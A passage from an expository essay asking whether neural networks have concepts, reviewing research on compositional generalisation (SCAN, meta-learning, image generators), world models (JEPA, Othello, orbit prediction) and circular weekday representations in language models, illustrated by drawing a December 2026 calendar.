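2. Only a system with built-in symbols and variables can do this reliably.
3. Neural networks have no built-in symbols and variables.

Hardly anyone disputes that this is true of standard networks. The experiments are mostly about whether a system can recombine parts without them.

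### The SCAN experiment

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, devised a test called SCAN. It is a miniature language with 13 words and 20,910 commands, each of which translates into a series of actions. For example:

jump opposite left and walk thrice → LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK

A learner who has worked out what "twice" does to "walk" should need only the meaning of "jump" to carry out "jump twice". The rule is translate(*x* twice) = translate(*x*) translate(*x*), where *x* can be anything.

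They trained recurrent networks, the usual language technology before today's transformers. When they trained on a random 80 per cent of the commands, the best network got 99.8 per cent of the rest right. Training on a random 4 per cent was enough to get about 93 per cent right. They then trained the networks on all the combinations with "walk", "run" and "look", but on "jump" only by itself, repeated thousands of times, and tested them on combinations with "jump". The best network got 1.2 per cent right, and the design that had done best over all the experiments got 0.08 per cent. Networks also did badly on commands that required more actions than any in training, where the best average was 20.8 per cent.

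Lake and Baroni added some combinations with "jump" to the training set, since it may seem unfair to expect a network to infer that "jump" is the same sort of word as "walk". The network got 38.3 per cent of the other combinations right when 8 were added, 77.8 per cent with 16 and 88.4 per cent with 32. The network did generalise, but a learner with the rule would not need 32 examples. Some of the errors were also strange. For example, one network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

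*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) replied that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation, and proposed also running the task backwards, from actions to commands. But a much newer network has shown the same gradual improvement. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on tasks that combine two operations. The model solved none of the tasks without combined examples in training, even with 64 attempts at each, and 33.6 per cent with 250 examples. Results ranged from 69 per cent when the operation "canvas" came last to zero when "crop" did. A general rule for combining operations should not depend so much on which operations they are, although some may be harder to carry out.

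### Training a network to recombine

Six years after introducing SCAN, Lake and Baroni (2023) showed how a network could pass it, in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They used meta-learning, which means training a network on many small learning problems so that it gets better at learning. In each round, a program made up a miniature language with random rules. The network received some instructions with their correct outputs, then a new instruction to carry out. Memorising the words didn't help because their meanings changed from one round to the next, so the network had to work out from the examples what each word did and how it combined with the others. The network was a standard transformer with about 1.4 million adjustable numbers and no added machinery for symbols.

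After 100,000 such problems, Lake and Baroni stopped training the network and gave it a new language, which they also taught to 25 people. In this language, "dax" meant a red circle and "lug" a blue one. "Fep" tripled whatever came before it, so "dax fep" meant three red circles. "Kiki" swapped what came before and after it, so "dax kiki lug" meant a blue circle, then a red one. People saw 14 examples and then carried out 10 new instructions. Their answers followed the rules exactly 80.7 per cent of the time, and the network's did 82.4 per cent of the time. When the answer had to be longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5 per cent and the network 77.8. Meta-learning also solved the "jump" test, with an error rate of 0.22 per cent, compared with 99.27 per cent for the same kind of transformer with ordinary training.

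The network's answers closely match people's partly because Lake and Baroni mixed typical human mistakes into the training answers, at about the rate people made them. When they took only the network's most probable answers, its most systematic version made no mistakes. The network failed completely on SCAN's longer action sequences. They conclude that meta-learning works for a standard network only when the new problem resembles the problems in training.

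The answers people gave in the study are also a problem for the rule view, because even if concepts are rules, people evidently use something else as well. About a fifth of the answers departed from the rules, and these mistakes had a pattern. In about a quarter of them, people treated every word, including words like "fep", as the name of one circle.

A network with no built-in variables thus recombined words about as well as people did. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that training must have produced something equivalent to variables inside the network. That may be true, but it would mean that a network can learn variables.

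### Relations between objects in pictures

Image generators have to recombine things in a picture, and early ones did this poorly. In *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, Conwell and Ullman (2022) tested DALL-E 2, then one of the best generators. They combined 15 relations, such as "on", "under", "touching" and "helping", with a small set of objects and characters to make 75 short prompts. On average, the 169 participants judged that 22.2 per cent of the images matched the prompt. The rate was lowest for spatial and other physical relations, at 16.9 per cent.

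We can learn more about concepts from the variation within a relation than from the average. Participants accepted 87 per cent of the images for "a child touching a bowl" but 11 per cent for "a monkey touching an iguana". DALL-E 2 could draw a spoon in a cup but not a cup on a spoon. Conwell and Ullman argue that a system with the relation "on" should be able to apply it to any pair of objects, and that DALL-E 2 probably succeeded with the spoon in the cup because its training data contained so many examples.

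Image generators have improved a great deal since then. *LogicVal* (Abraham, Alirezaie and Rahnama, 2026) asked four of them for scenes of coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders. Each request gave the number of objects and one or more constraints, such as "every cube has a sphere behind it". An image passed only if it had the right number of objects and met all the constraints. The researchers labelled the objects in the images by hand, and a logic program checked the labels.

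| Constraints in the request | Gemini-3-Pro-Image | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 85% | 58% |
| Three | 48% | 20% |
| Six | 20% | 0% |

The other two generators, FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image, met fewer than 4 per cent of the single constraints and never met three together.

Gemini-3-Pro-Image scored 91 to 98 per cent on constraints on single objects. Its lowest score, 53 per cent, was on conditional constraints about several objects, such as "only red objects can be to the right of any object". Many of GPT-Image-2's failures were counting errors. Its score for single constraints would rise from 58 to 83 per cent if the number of objects were ignored.

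Some requests were impossible, and the models were instructed to leave the scene empty for these. Gemini-3-Pro-Image did so for 23 per cent of them, and the other models almost never did. This is poor evidence that the models have concepts, since someone who has a concept can use it to reject impossible cases.

The figures may understate what the two commercial models can do. To save money, Abraham and colleagues ran them on cheaper settings and made one image per prompt. They also used only 25 satisfiable requests with three constraints and 25 with six.

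### Why combinations are harder than their parts

Some of the decline in the table comes from multiplying probabilities. If a system meets each constraint 58 per cent of the time, and the constraints are independent, it will meet three at once about 20 per cent of the time (0.58³ ≈ 0.195) and six about 4 per cent. GPT-Image-2's scores of 20 and 0 are close to this. For Gemini-3-Pro-Image, the same calculation gives 61 and 38 per cent, well above its actual 48 and 20. The constraints seem to have interfered with one another in its case, though the samples are too small to be sure.

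Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, found that multiplication also affects how diffusion models learn. They trained small models on pictures of a circle or triangle, red or blue, large or small, and left out some of the eight combinations. The models first learned the combinations they were shown. By about the twentieth pass through the data, they could draw missing combinations that differed from a familiar one in a single property. At around the fortieth pass, they suddenly became able to draw the small blue triangle, which differed from every familiar combination in at least two properties. They had learned shapes and sizes much earlier, but could not draw the triangle until they could also control colour.

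The paper offers a simple formula for this. Suppose a task requires *n* separate abilities, and the model has a chance *p* of acquiring each one at every step of training. The probability that it has them all after *t* steps is

P = (1 − (1 − *p*)ᵗ)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.1, a single ability has a 65 per cent chance of being in place after 10 steps and an 88 per cent chance after 20. For a task that needs six abilities, the chances that all six are in place are 8 and 46 per cent. Someone who measured only the whole task would see little progress and then a rapid rise, although each ability had improved steadily.

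Okawa and colleagues' models eventually recombined properties perfectly without built-in variables, but this depended on the training pictures. In one set of pictures, some properties tended to occur together. A model trained on that set drew triangles when asked for circles, and further training on the missing combinations did not fix this. Okawa and colleagues caution that such small experiments can suggest hypotheses about large generators but can't settle them.

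A calendar page requires many things to be right at once. If a generator drew each of December's 31 dates correctly 98 per cent of the time, and its errors were independent, only 53 per cent of its pages would be free of mistakes. The errors of a person who uses the next-day function are not independent, because one wrong step usually shifts all the dates after it.

### Pictures as mosaics of patches

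*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) addresses why diffusion models can make new pictures. In theory, a model that learned its training task perfectly could only reproduce its training pictures. At each step, it would move the noisy image towards the training pictures most likely to have produced it. The closer the image got to one of them, the more strongly the model would move it towards that picture, until the result was an exact copy. Since diffusion models do make new pictures, something must prevent them from learning the task perfectly.

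Kamb and Ganguli found two such limits in convolutional networks, which pass the same small filters over every part of an image. One is locality: at each step, the change to a pixel depends only on the pixels in a window around it. The other is equivariance, which means that the network treats the same surroundings in the same way wherever they are in the picture. They then worked out the best that a network could do within these limits. It would compare the patch *p* around each pixel with every patch *q* in the training pictures and give each a weight

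W(*q*) ∝ exp(−‖*p* − √α *q*‖² / 2(1 − α))

Here α rises from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished picture. The pixel moves towards the weighted average of the patches' central pixels. As the noise disappears, the closest patch gets nearly all the weight. But the closest patch can come from a different training picture in each part of the canvas, so the result is a mosaic of pieces that fit their surroundings.

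The simplest case has two training pictures, one all black and one all white. A perfect learner could produce only these two. With windows of three by three pixels, the theory allows a huge number of black-and-white patterns in which every pixel has the majority colour of its own window. Kamb and Ganguli also tested the theory against trained networks, using the same starting noise for the theory and the network. For the best network on each of four sets of small pictures, the theory accounted for at least 94 per cent of the variation in a typical image.

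It even predicted particular mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. The window shrinks as the image forms, and in the late stages it is less than about five pixels wide. Part of the image can then become a leg without any information about how many legs are elsewhere.

Kamb and Ganguli did not study calendars, but we can infer what their theory would predict. Early in the process, when the window is large, the page would settle into a grid with a smudge in each cell. The strokes that turn a smudge into a 17 or an 18 would come later, when the window might be smaller than a cell. Each smudge could then become a well-formed number regardless of the numbers around it, so the page could have two 17ths for the same reason that a picture of trousers can have three legs.

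This works only if the window is smaller than a cell at that stage. If it covered two neighbouring cells, across or down, the best-fitting patches would have 17 to the right of 16 and below 10, as on printed pages. If every pair of neighbours on a page is right, the whole sequence is right, because each date determines the next. So the theory can explain a page on which each number is well drawn but the order is wrong, but not a page that has two 17ths even though all the neighbouring dates match. With larger windows, the mistakes should be mismatches between distant parts of the page, such as "December" in the title and a last row that stops at 30.

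The theory also fits current generators less well than the small networks it was made for. Many diffusion models have attention layers, which let distant parts of an image influence each other directly. For one such model, Kamb and Ganguli accounted for about 77 per cent of the variation in a typical image, and attention seemed to turn the mosaic of patches into more coherent objects. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the theory to another family of diffusion models but leaves out attention. Patches are therefore a plausible cause of faulty pages from older or simpler generators, but it is only a guess that they cause the faults in pages from the latest ones.

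### Recombination through scale

The strongest reply to the rule view is that ordinary networks learn to recombine parts if they are large enough and have suitable training data. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, tested this with multilayer perceptrons, which are among the simplest neural networks. They built artificial tasks by combining up to *K* modules from a stock of *M*, so the number of possible tasks grew exponentially with *K*. They trained networks on some tasks and tested them on the rest.

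Larger networks and more training tasks improved results on the new combinations. With 16 modules and up to three in each task, the networks' answers accounted for 95 to 100 per cent of the variation in the correct ones. The networks did about as well whether the researchers specified the task directly, described it in words or gave examples of it. The number of training tasks required grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks, so the networks can't have been memorising them all.

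Redhardt and colleagues also proved that a network can approximate every task in such a family, to within an error ε, with a number of neurons on the order of 1/√ε + *M*. Each extra module therefore adds only a fixed number of neurons, whereas a network that memorised every combination would need exponentially many. The proof shows that a solution this small exists, but not that training will always find it.

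The result is evidence against the premise that only a system with built-in symbols and variables can recombine reliably. It isn't evidence against the premise that having a concept requires recombination, which Redhardt and colleagues use as their test. Fodor and Pylyshyn might still say that a network that represents the parts of a task and puts them together has implemented a language of thought. But if a network can implement one, it no longer follows that networks can't have concepts.

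Scale is not enough unless every module appears in training and the modules appear in connected combinations. Results also get worse if some modules are rare. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about networks that recognise images. In its basic experiments, accuracy was 27 to 95 per cent lower on new combinations than on familiar ones. Adding more pictures of the familiar combinations did not solve the problem, but training on a greater variety of combinations helped.

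Calendar pages ought to meet these conditions, since every date, weekday and length of month is common in pictures. The difficulty may be that the request is incomplete. Redhardt and colleagues mostly studied tasks with a complete description, and they note that real task descriptions can be ambiguous or incomplete. A request for "December 2026" doesn't specify that the month has 31 days and starts on a Tuesday, so a generator has to supply these parts before it can combine them.

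## The view that a concept belongs to a model of the world

A person who draws December 2026 also has to supply the missing facts. Some researchers think that people do this with a world model, an internal picture of how things work, and that having a concept means having it as part of such a model. On this view, we understand a calendar page through what it stands for. Each date names a day, and each day happens only once. A page with two 17ths describes a month that could not happen, so anyone who reads the page this way can reject it without having learned a rule against repeated dates.

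The computer scientist Yann LeCun is a prominent supporter of this view. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) defines common sense as the ability to use models of the world to fill in information that perception and memory don't provide, for example by predicting the future. Working out that December 2026 begins on a Tuesday is a small case of such prediction.

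### Model building and pattern recognition

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) argue in detail that a concept belongs to a model of the world. They distinguish a pattern recogniser, which finds features that predict a label or a score, from a model builder, which works out what produced the data and can then explain them and imagine how they might have been different. They describe a concept as "a model of the class", which people can use for tasks they have never practised.

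Lake and colleagues use handwritten letters as one example. Someone who sees a single letter from an unfamiliar alphabet can recognise other people's versions of it, write it, divide it into strokes, and invent more letters in the same style. They attribute all of these abilities to knowing how a person produces the letter. They had built a program that represents each letter as a short procedure for moving a pen, and it recognised new letters from one example about as well as people did. Neural networks could also generate convincing digits, but the steps they used bore little resemblance to writing, and the same is true of diffusion models.

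Another example is Frostbite, a 1983 video game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. A network called DQN practised for about 924 hours and scored less than a tenth of what a professional player managed after two hours. Later versions reached 96 per cent of the professional's score, but they too needed a great deal of practice. People can also change their goal without more practice, for example to get the lowest possible score or to touch every ice floe exactly once. DQN would have needed retraining for each new goal.

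One reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair, because people come to the game with years of experience and DQN started with none. Lake and colleagues agreed, and replied that this was their point. They argued that people learn quickly because they already have models of objects and of other people's goals. Their reply doesn't settle whether a network with enough varied experience would form such models too, but they suggested a way to test this. If a network has learned something like Newton's mechanics from watching balls bounce in a box, it should also cope with more balls, other shapes and a tilted box.

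### Predicting without drawing

LeCun's version of the view is about what a machine should learn to predict. Dawid and LeCun point out that a network trained to make a single prediction of the missing part of an image learns to produce the average of all the possibilities, which is a blur. Nobody can predict every detail of a scene, and most decisions depend on only a few.

LeCun therefore proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts a summary of the missing part instead of its pixels. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) sets out the steps. A network *f* turns the visible part *x* into a list of numbers, and does the same for the hidden part *y*. A second network *g* then tries to predict the numbers for the hidden part from the numbers for the visible part and any extra information *c*, such as an action:

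z_x = *f*(*x*), z_y = *f*(*y*), ẑ_y = *g*(z_x, *c*)

Training reduces the distance between the prediction ẑ_y and z_y. The network can leave out whatever it cannot predict, such as the grain of the paper under a calendar. But if *f* left out everything and gave every picture the same numbers, the predictions would be perfect but useless, so engineers have to prevent this. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports a simple way to do so. Its model has only 15 million adjustable numbers and planned actions up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pre-trained networks.

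In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas, LeCun and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA, a video version of JEPA, in the way psychologists test infants. They showed it pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible. In an impossible video, a ball might roll behind a screen and never come out. They measured surprise as the distance between what the model predicted and what happened next. Surprise was higher for the impossible video in 98 per cent of pairs on one benchmark, 66 per cent on a second and 62 per cent on a third, where guessing would give 50. A network that predicted pixels and two models that answer questions about videos in text did barely better than untrained networks.

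This is evidence that a network can learn some of Spelke's principles without having them built in. Even a version trained on about a week of video did better than chance. But V-JEPA was not reliably better than an untrained network at detecting when one solid object passed through another or when a collision was physically impossible. The comparison with the text models, which are now old, is also uneven, because Garrido and colleagues could not measure surprise in those models and had to prompt them to identify the impossible video.

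*From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, cites further support for LeCun's view. In one study it covers, the internal states of video models were informative about actions because the models had learned to predict, not because they had learned to reconstruct the picture. By contrast, *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls video generation a direct and comprehensive route to a world model. LeCun has since left Meta to build systems based on his approach at a new company, AMI, according to CNIL's *From language models to world models*. V-JEPA cannot take the calendar-drawing test because it produces no pictures.

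### Parts and what they are for

Gary Marcus applied the view to image generators in his 2022 essay *Form, function, and the giant gulf between drawing a picture and understanding*. He asked whether the systems make good images, whether the images match the request, and whether the systems understand the world behind the images. He answered yes to the first question and "mixed" to the second. The third was hard to test because, if someone asks for an impossible scene and gets a strange picture, nobody can say what the right picture would have been.

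After a conversation with the philosopher David Chalmers, Marcus tried image requests that have a right answer but describe a part only by its function. He asked for a bicycle with labels on the parts that roll on the ground, and for a white bike with the parts you push with your feet coloured orange. He gave Stable Diffusion, then a leading generator, ten tries at a person with "the parts that hold things" in purple, and counted one very marginal success. People have since tried such requests on much better systems.

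Marcus concluded that a system that fails these requests doesn't understand what wheels are or what they are for. His own results suggest that some of the failures have a simpler cause: the generators had trouble putting a colour on the right part. They also struggled with "a white bicycle with green wheels", which names the part outright. A system with this problem will fail whether or not it knows which parts roll. Someone who understands a thing fairly well can also draw it badly, as Lawson's cyclists did when they drew the chain around both wheels despite knowing what it was for.

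### Two histories that lead to the same state

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test that doesn't depend on drawing, for systems that produce sequences. The paper treats a world as a set of states with rules for moving from one to another. In a calendar, the states are days and each day leads to the next.

Checking whether a system's next step is legal can be a very misleading test of whether it has a model of the world. A program that always added one to the date would be right on 353 of the 365 days in a year, or 97 per cent, without representing months. Vafa and colleagues give a more extreme example, a version of Connect 4 with 1,000 rows in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. The only illegal move is to choose a full column, so a program that picks columns at random, without representing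 the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

A result from the 1950s, the Myhill–Nerode theorem, shows what to look for instead. Any two different states can be told apart by some continuation that is legal from one and not from the other, but that continuation may be long. If we look only at the numbers, lists of dates starting on 2 November and 2 December can continue identically for 28 more days. Only the 29th step, to the 31st, is legal in one month and not in the other. So Vafa and colleagues compare whole continuations, in two ways:

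- They take two histories that lead to the same state and check whether the system accepts the same continuations after both. "Today is 16 December" and "yesterday was 15 December" should have the same future. The score, which they call compression precision, is in effect the share of such pairs that the system treats alike.
- They take histories that lead to different states and check whether the system finds the continuations that separate them. Recall is the share of the real differences that it finds, and precision is the share of its differences that are real.

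They applied this to networks that give directions. From records of taxi journeys in Manhattan, they built routes on a map with 4,580 intersections and trained transformers to predict the next turn. The networks received an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east", but never the map. One learned from the shortest routes, one from routes that were shortest after street lengths were randomly changed to imitate traffic, and one from random routes.

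| Training routes | Next turn legal | Same state treated alike | Real differences found | Routes valid, no detours | Routes valid, half the turns random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 10% | 20% | 99% | 0% |
| Shortest with traffic | 100% | 5% | 24% | 96% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 100% | 50% | 100% | 99% | 97% |

The first network found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time for pairs of places that were not in its training data. But when Vafa and colleagues introduced detours by replacing 1 per cent of its turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 per cent. When they replaced 10 per cent of the turns, it fell to 8 per cent.

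They also reconstructed the street map that each network's directions implied. Even the map from the network trained on random wandering had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. Occasional errors alone did not explain this, because when they added errors at the same rate to correct directions, the reconstructed map stayed much closer to the real one.

Still, that network handled detours very well, even though it treated histories with the same endpoint differently half the time. The test is strict, because a system fails on a pair of histories if it accepts even one continuation after one history and rejects it after the other. A poor score therefore shows that a network lacks an exact model, but a network with an inexact one may be reliable enough for most purposes. The results for GPT-4, a language model from 2023, are similarly hard to interpret. It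 solved every puzzle in a set about three people in three seats, but when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it treated them alike only 21 per cent of the time.

### Orbits and forces

A network with a world model should also find it easier to learn something new that depends on the model. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with planets. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be because he had found that orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance *r* between them:

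*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation. They then trained it a little further on a few examples of the force acting on a planet, and had it predict the rest. If the network had been using Newton's law to predict the positions, this should have been easy, but its force predictions were poor.

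To see what the network was doing instead, they ran a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of the network's predictions. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)), which doesn't include distance. When they gave a simple prediction method the true masses, speeds and positions, the same search recovered Newton's law all five times. The search returns some formula for almost any numbers, so the network may not follow any of the five formulas, but they show that its predictions weren't based on anything like the true law.

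They also gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions in a solar system and ten values of the force, without saying the values were forces. The models' estimates of the other values were mostly poor. All three models can state Newton's law, so their poor estimates are a little like reciting the rules of a calendar and then drawing a bad one. However, a person who wasn't told the numbers were forces might not have thought of Newton's law either.

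In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the network started training with no information about which bins were next to each other. It never learned this accurately, and without accurate distances it couldn't compute a force that depends on them. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead and added some noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up.

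The network then learned, but what it learned depended on how many past positions it could see. With 100 positions, its internal activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly. With only two, it encoded the force almost perfectly. A short calculation makes this less surprising. If a planet's last two positions are **r**₋₁ and **r**₀, and the time between them is Δ*t*, its next position is approximately

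**r**₁ ≈ 2**r**₀ − **r**₋₁ + **a**(Δ*t*)²

where **a** is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network that sees only two positions has to work out **a** to do better than a straight line. With 100 positions it can fit an ellipse and continue the curve, and this actually gave more accurate predictions.

So an ordinary transformer can represent Newton's force. But the network that relied on the shape of the orbit was more accurate, though Liu and colleagues expect it to do worse in situations unlike its training. A calendar page also has a shape that a system could learn. Putting date *d* in cell *d* + *s* gives a correct page whether or not the system represents one day as following another, just as a network can use an ellipse to get the right positions without representing force.

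### The board inside the network

The best-known evidence that networks form world models comes from Othello, a board game in which players turn over each other's discs. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves such as "A4", without giving it the rules or any description of the board. It learned to make legal moves, and the researchers found that they could read the contents of each square from its internal activity. When they altered that activity to encode a different board, the network's moves changed to suit the altered board, which showed that the network was using the stored board to choose its moves.

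*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) examined the same network, which had been trained on games of random legal moves. A simple linear formula could read the network's representation of the board if discs were labelled as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models and found that they all learned similar features of the board.

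Others doubt that the network has a single model of the game. In the orbit paper, Vafa and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis that described the Othello network as a "bag of heuristics", many local rules that each cover a few squares or situations. With enough such rules, the network could get the board right almost every time without a general procedure for turning discs over.

Vafa and colleagues' own results were mixed. In the 2024 study, a network trained on synthetic games passed the test of histories and played almost perfectly after forced detours. A network trained on championship games failed both tests, though it had done equally well on the older ones. Experts play only a small part of the possible games, so a network trained on their games is less likely to learn to represent boards in general.

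The 2025 study found that when Othello networks predicted the whole board, the prediction was often wrong but still allowed exactly the right set of legal moves. It concluded that the networks recover just enough of the board to choose a legal move, which fits how they were trained. But it also reports that training on Othello helped a transformer a great deal with new questions about the board. For instance, the transformer learned to judge which player had more discs with 95.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 75.4 per cent for one without that training. The number of discs depends on the whole board, so the network must have kept more of it than the legal moves require.

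Perhaps the two sides disagree more about what to call a model than about the network. If many local rules together give the right answer in every position, they work as well as a general rule. The difference matters in positions that the local rules don't cover.

### Physics in generated video

The same question applies to video generators and the laws of physics. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* (2024), Kang and colleagues trained diffusion models on simulated videos of simple shapes moving and colliding under known laws. The models did very well on cases like those in training. They failed on cases outside that range, where they seemed to imitate the nearest training example instead of applying a law. Colour mattered most in determining which example was nearest, followed by size, speed and then shape. Someone who understood the motion would use speed and ignore colour,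 so this order is good evidence that the models had learned from appearances. However, the evidence comes from small models and an artificial world.

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a benchmark based on real events. A model sees the start of a filmed experiment and continues it, and a program compares the result with what really happened. This is harder to score than a calendar page, because a video can differ from the recording and still be physically possible. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, checked the benchmark, refined 57.6 per cent of its samples and improved more than a third of its prompts. The ranking of six video models then changed considerably. The agreement between the old and new rankings was 0.46, where 1 means identical, which corresponds to about 4 of the 15 pairs of models changing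 order. Small differences between models on the original version are therefore weak evidence of which one understands physics better.

Interactive world models go a step further and let a user act inside the video. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains how one of them, Genie, works. During training, it looks at successive frames and infers what action might have led from one to the next, although nobody has labelled the actions. It then learns a function that predicts the next internal state from the current state and the action:

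z_(t+1) = *F*(z_t, a_t)

This has the same form as the rules of a world in Vafa and colleagues' sense. The tutorial notes, though, that *F* is not a model of physical dynamics taken from an environment. Genie learns it from regularities in video, so it may have the same weakness as Kang and colleagues' models. LeCun (2026) argues that a world model should predict the consequences of imagined actions well enough for a system to search through them and choose a plan, which requires more than generating a convincing next frame.

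### Calendars as conventions

Knowing how objects fall and collide may have little to do with drawing calendars. Unlike the way objects fall, the seven-day week is a human convention, and nobody could discover it by watching videos of the world. Drawing the page takes arithmetic, since one has to count to 31 and start a new row after every seventh cell. A video model that shows balls passing through walls might still draw perfect calendars, and V-JEPA's success with hidden balls gives no reason to expect it to have any concept of December.

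Supporters of the view can reply that a world model need not be a model of physics. For Vafa and colleagues, it can represent anything with states and rules for moving between them, including games and logic puzzles. The rules of Othello are conventions, and so are the letters that Lake and colleagues explain by the movements of a pen.

The calendar is only partly a convention. People chose the names of the days and the length of the week, but not the fact that one day follows another and never returns. In September 1752, Britain skipped eleven dates without skipping any days, so Wednesday the 2nd was followed by Thursday the 14th. A system that had learned only to add one would label that Thursday the 3rd. Someone who thinks of dates as names for days can see why the numbers jumped while the weekdays continued in order.

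This reply makes the view hard to distinguish from the view that a concept is a rule, because if any set of states and rules counts as a world, the next-day function is itself a small world model. The remaining difference is what else we should expect of someone who has the concept. A person could follow the rule knowing only which number to write next, but someone who also knew what the numbers stand for would realise that, if a page had two 17ths, a dental appointment on "the 17th" could be on either day.

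## The view that trained networks already contain concepts

Realising that two 17ths would make an appointment ambiguous requires connecting dates with plans and other people. Some would say that having a concept is just having enough connections of this kind. On this view, a concept and a pattern differ only in degree. A system that has learned that 17 usually appears to the right of 16 has a pattern. If it uses the same knowledge to say what day follows the 16th, work out how long it is until Christmas and find the mistake in someone else's calendar, the pattern has become general enough, and has enough uses, to count as a concept.

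Two theories of human concepts fit this view. Prototype theory, which grew out of Eleanor Rosch's experiments in the 1970s, holds that people store a typical example or a weighted list of features and compare new things with it. This explains why people are faster to recognise a robin as a bird than to recognise a penguin as one, and it makes category membership a matter of degree. Conceptual-role theories hold that a concept is defined by the part it plays in thinking, including what we infer from it and what leads us to apply it. Someone who infers from "today is the 17th" that yesterday was the 16th, but not that the 24th is a week away, has a partial grasp of dates.

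Prototype theory alone doesn't explain well what makes a calendar correct. A page with two 17ths closely resembles a typical calendar, so judged by similarity it would count as a very good one. People also rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, although they know that a number is either odd or not. Conceptual-role theories can explain why the page is wrong, because only one day can be "the day after the 16th". To support the view that trained networks already contain concepts, researchers therefore have to find something inside a network that it uses for several purposes.

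Kelly argues in *Beyond Pattern Matching* that "pattern matching" describes a language model's training objective and not the system that training produces. This is a reply to the many people who think that a language model can't contain concepts because training only rewards it for predicting the next token. Kelly compares calling a model a pattern matcher to describing a river as gravity acting on water, which is true but doesn't explain the river's course. The argument shows only that we have to look inside language models to find out what they have learned, and Kelly doesn't conclude that they reason as people do.

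### Weekdays on a circle

Each layer of a language model represents a word as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for shapes among these points. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each point by adding a few of those directions. They grouped similar directions and plotted the points using one group at a time. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, they found the days of the week on a circle in calendar order, and similar circles for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B, a larger model, also had circles for days and months.

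A shape inside a network may have no effect on what the network does. To test whether this one has an effect, Engels and colleagues gave three models questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". The questions covered every starting day or month and every interval up to a full cycle.

| Model | Weekdays correct, out of 49 | Months correct, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
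| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing | 7 | 12 |

They then interfered with the two larger models while these were answering. If we number the days from 0 to 6, day *a* belongs at this point on the circle:

(cos(2π*a*/7), sin(2π*a*/7))

In a question about Monday, for example, the researchers might move the model's point on the circle to where Thursday belongs, and replace the rest of that layer's representation of the word with an average over all the questions. If the model uses the circle to identify the starting day, it should now favour Saturday when asked for "two days from Monday". In the early layers, this changed the model's preferences almost as much as copying in the whole layer from a question about Thursday. The effect was clearest for weekdays.

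These two models use the circle to represent the starting day. GPT-2 also has a circle but answered no better than chance, so having one isn't enough to answer correctly.

### Addition as rotation

A circle suggests an easy way to add days. Each day is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4 degrees. If Sunday is at 0, Saturday is at 308.6 degrees, and two more days bring us to 411.4. That is one full turn plus 51.4 degrees, which is Monday.

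Mathematicians call this arithmetic modulo 7, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by seven: 6 + 2 = 8, which leaves 1. It is the arithmetic of the calendar because each row has seven cells. If there are *s* blanks before the 1st, and Sunday's column is number 0, date *d* belongs in column

(*d* + *s* − 1) mod 7

For Christmas Day 2026, *s* is 2, so the sum is 26. The remainder is 5, which is Friday.

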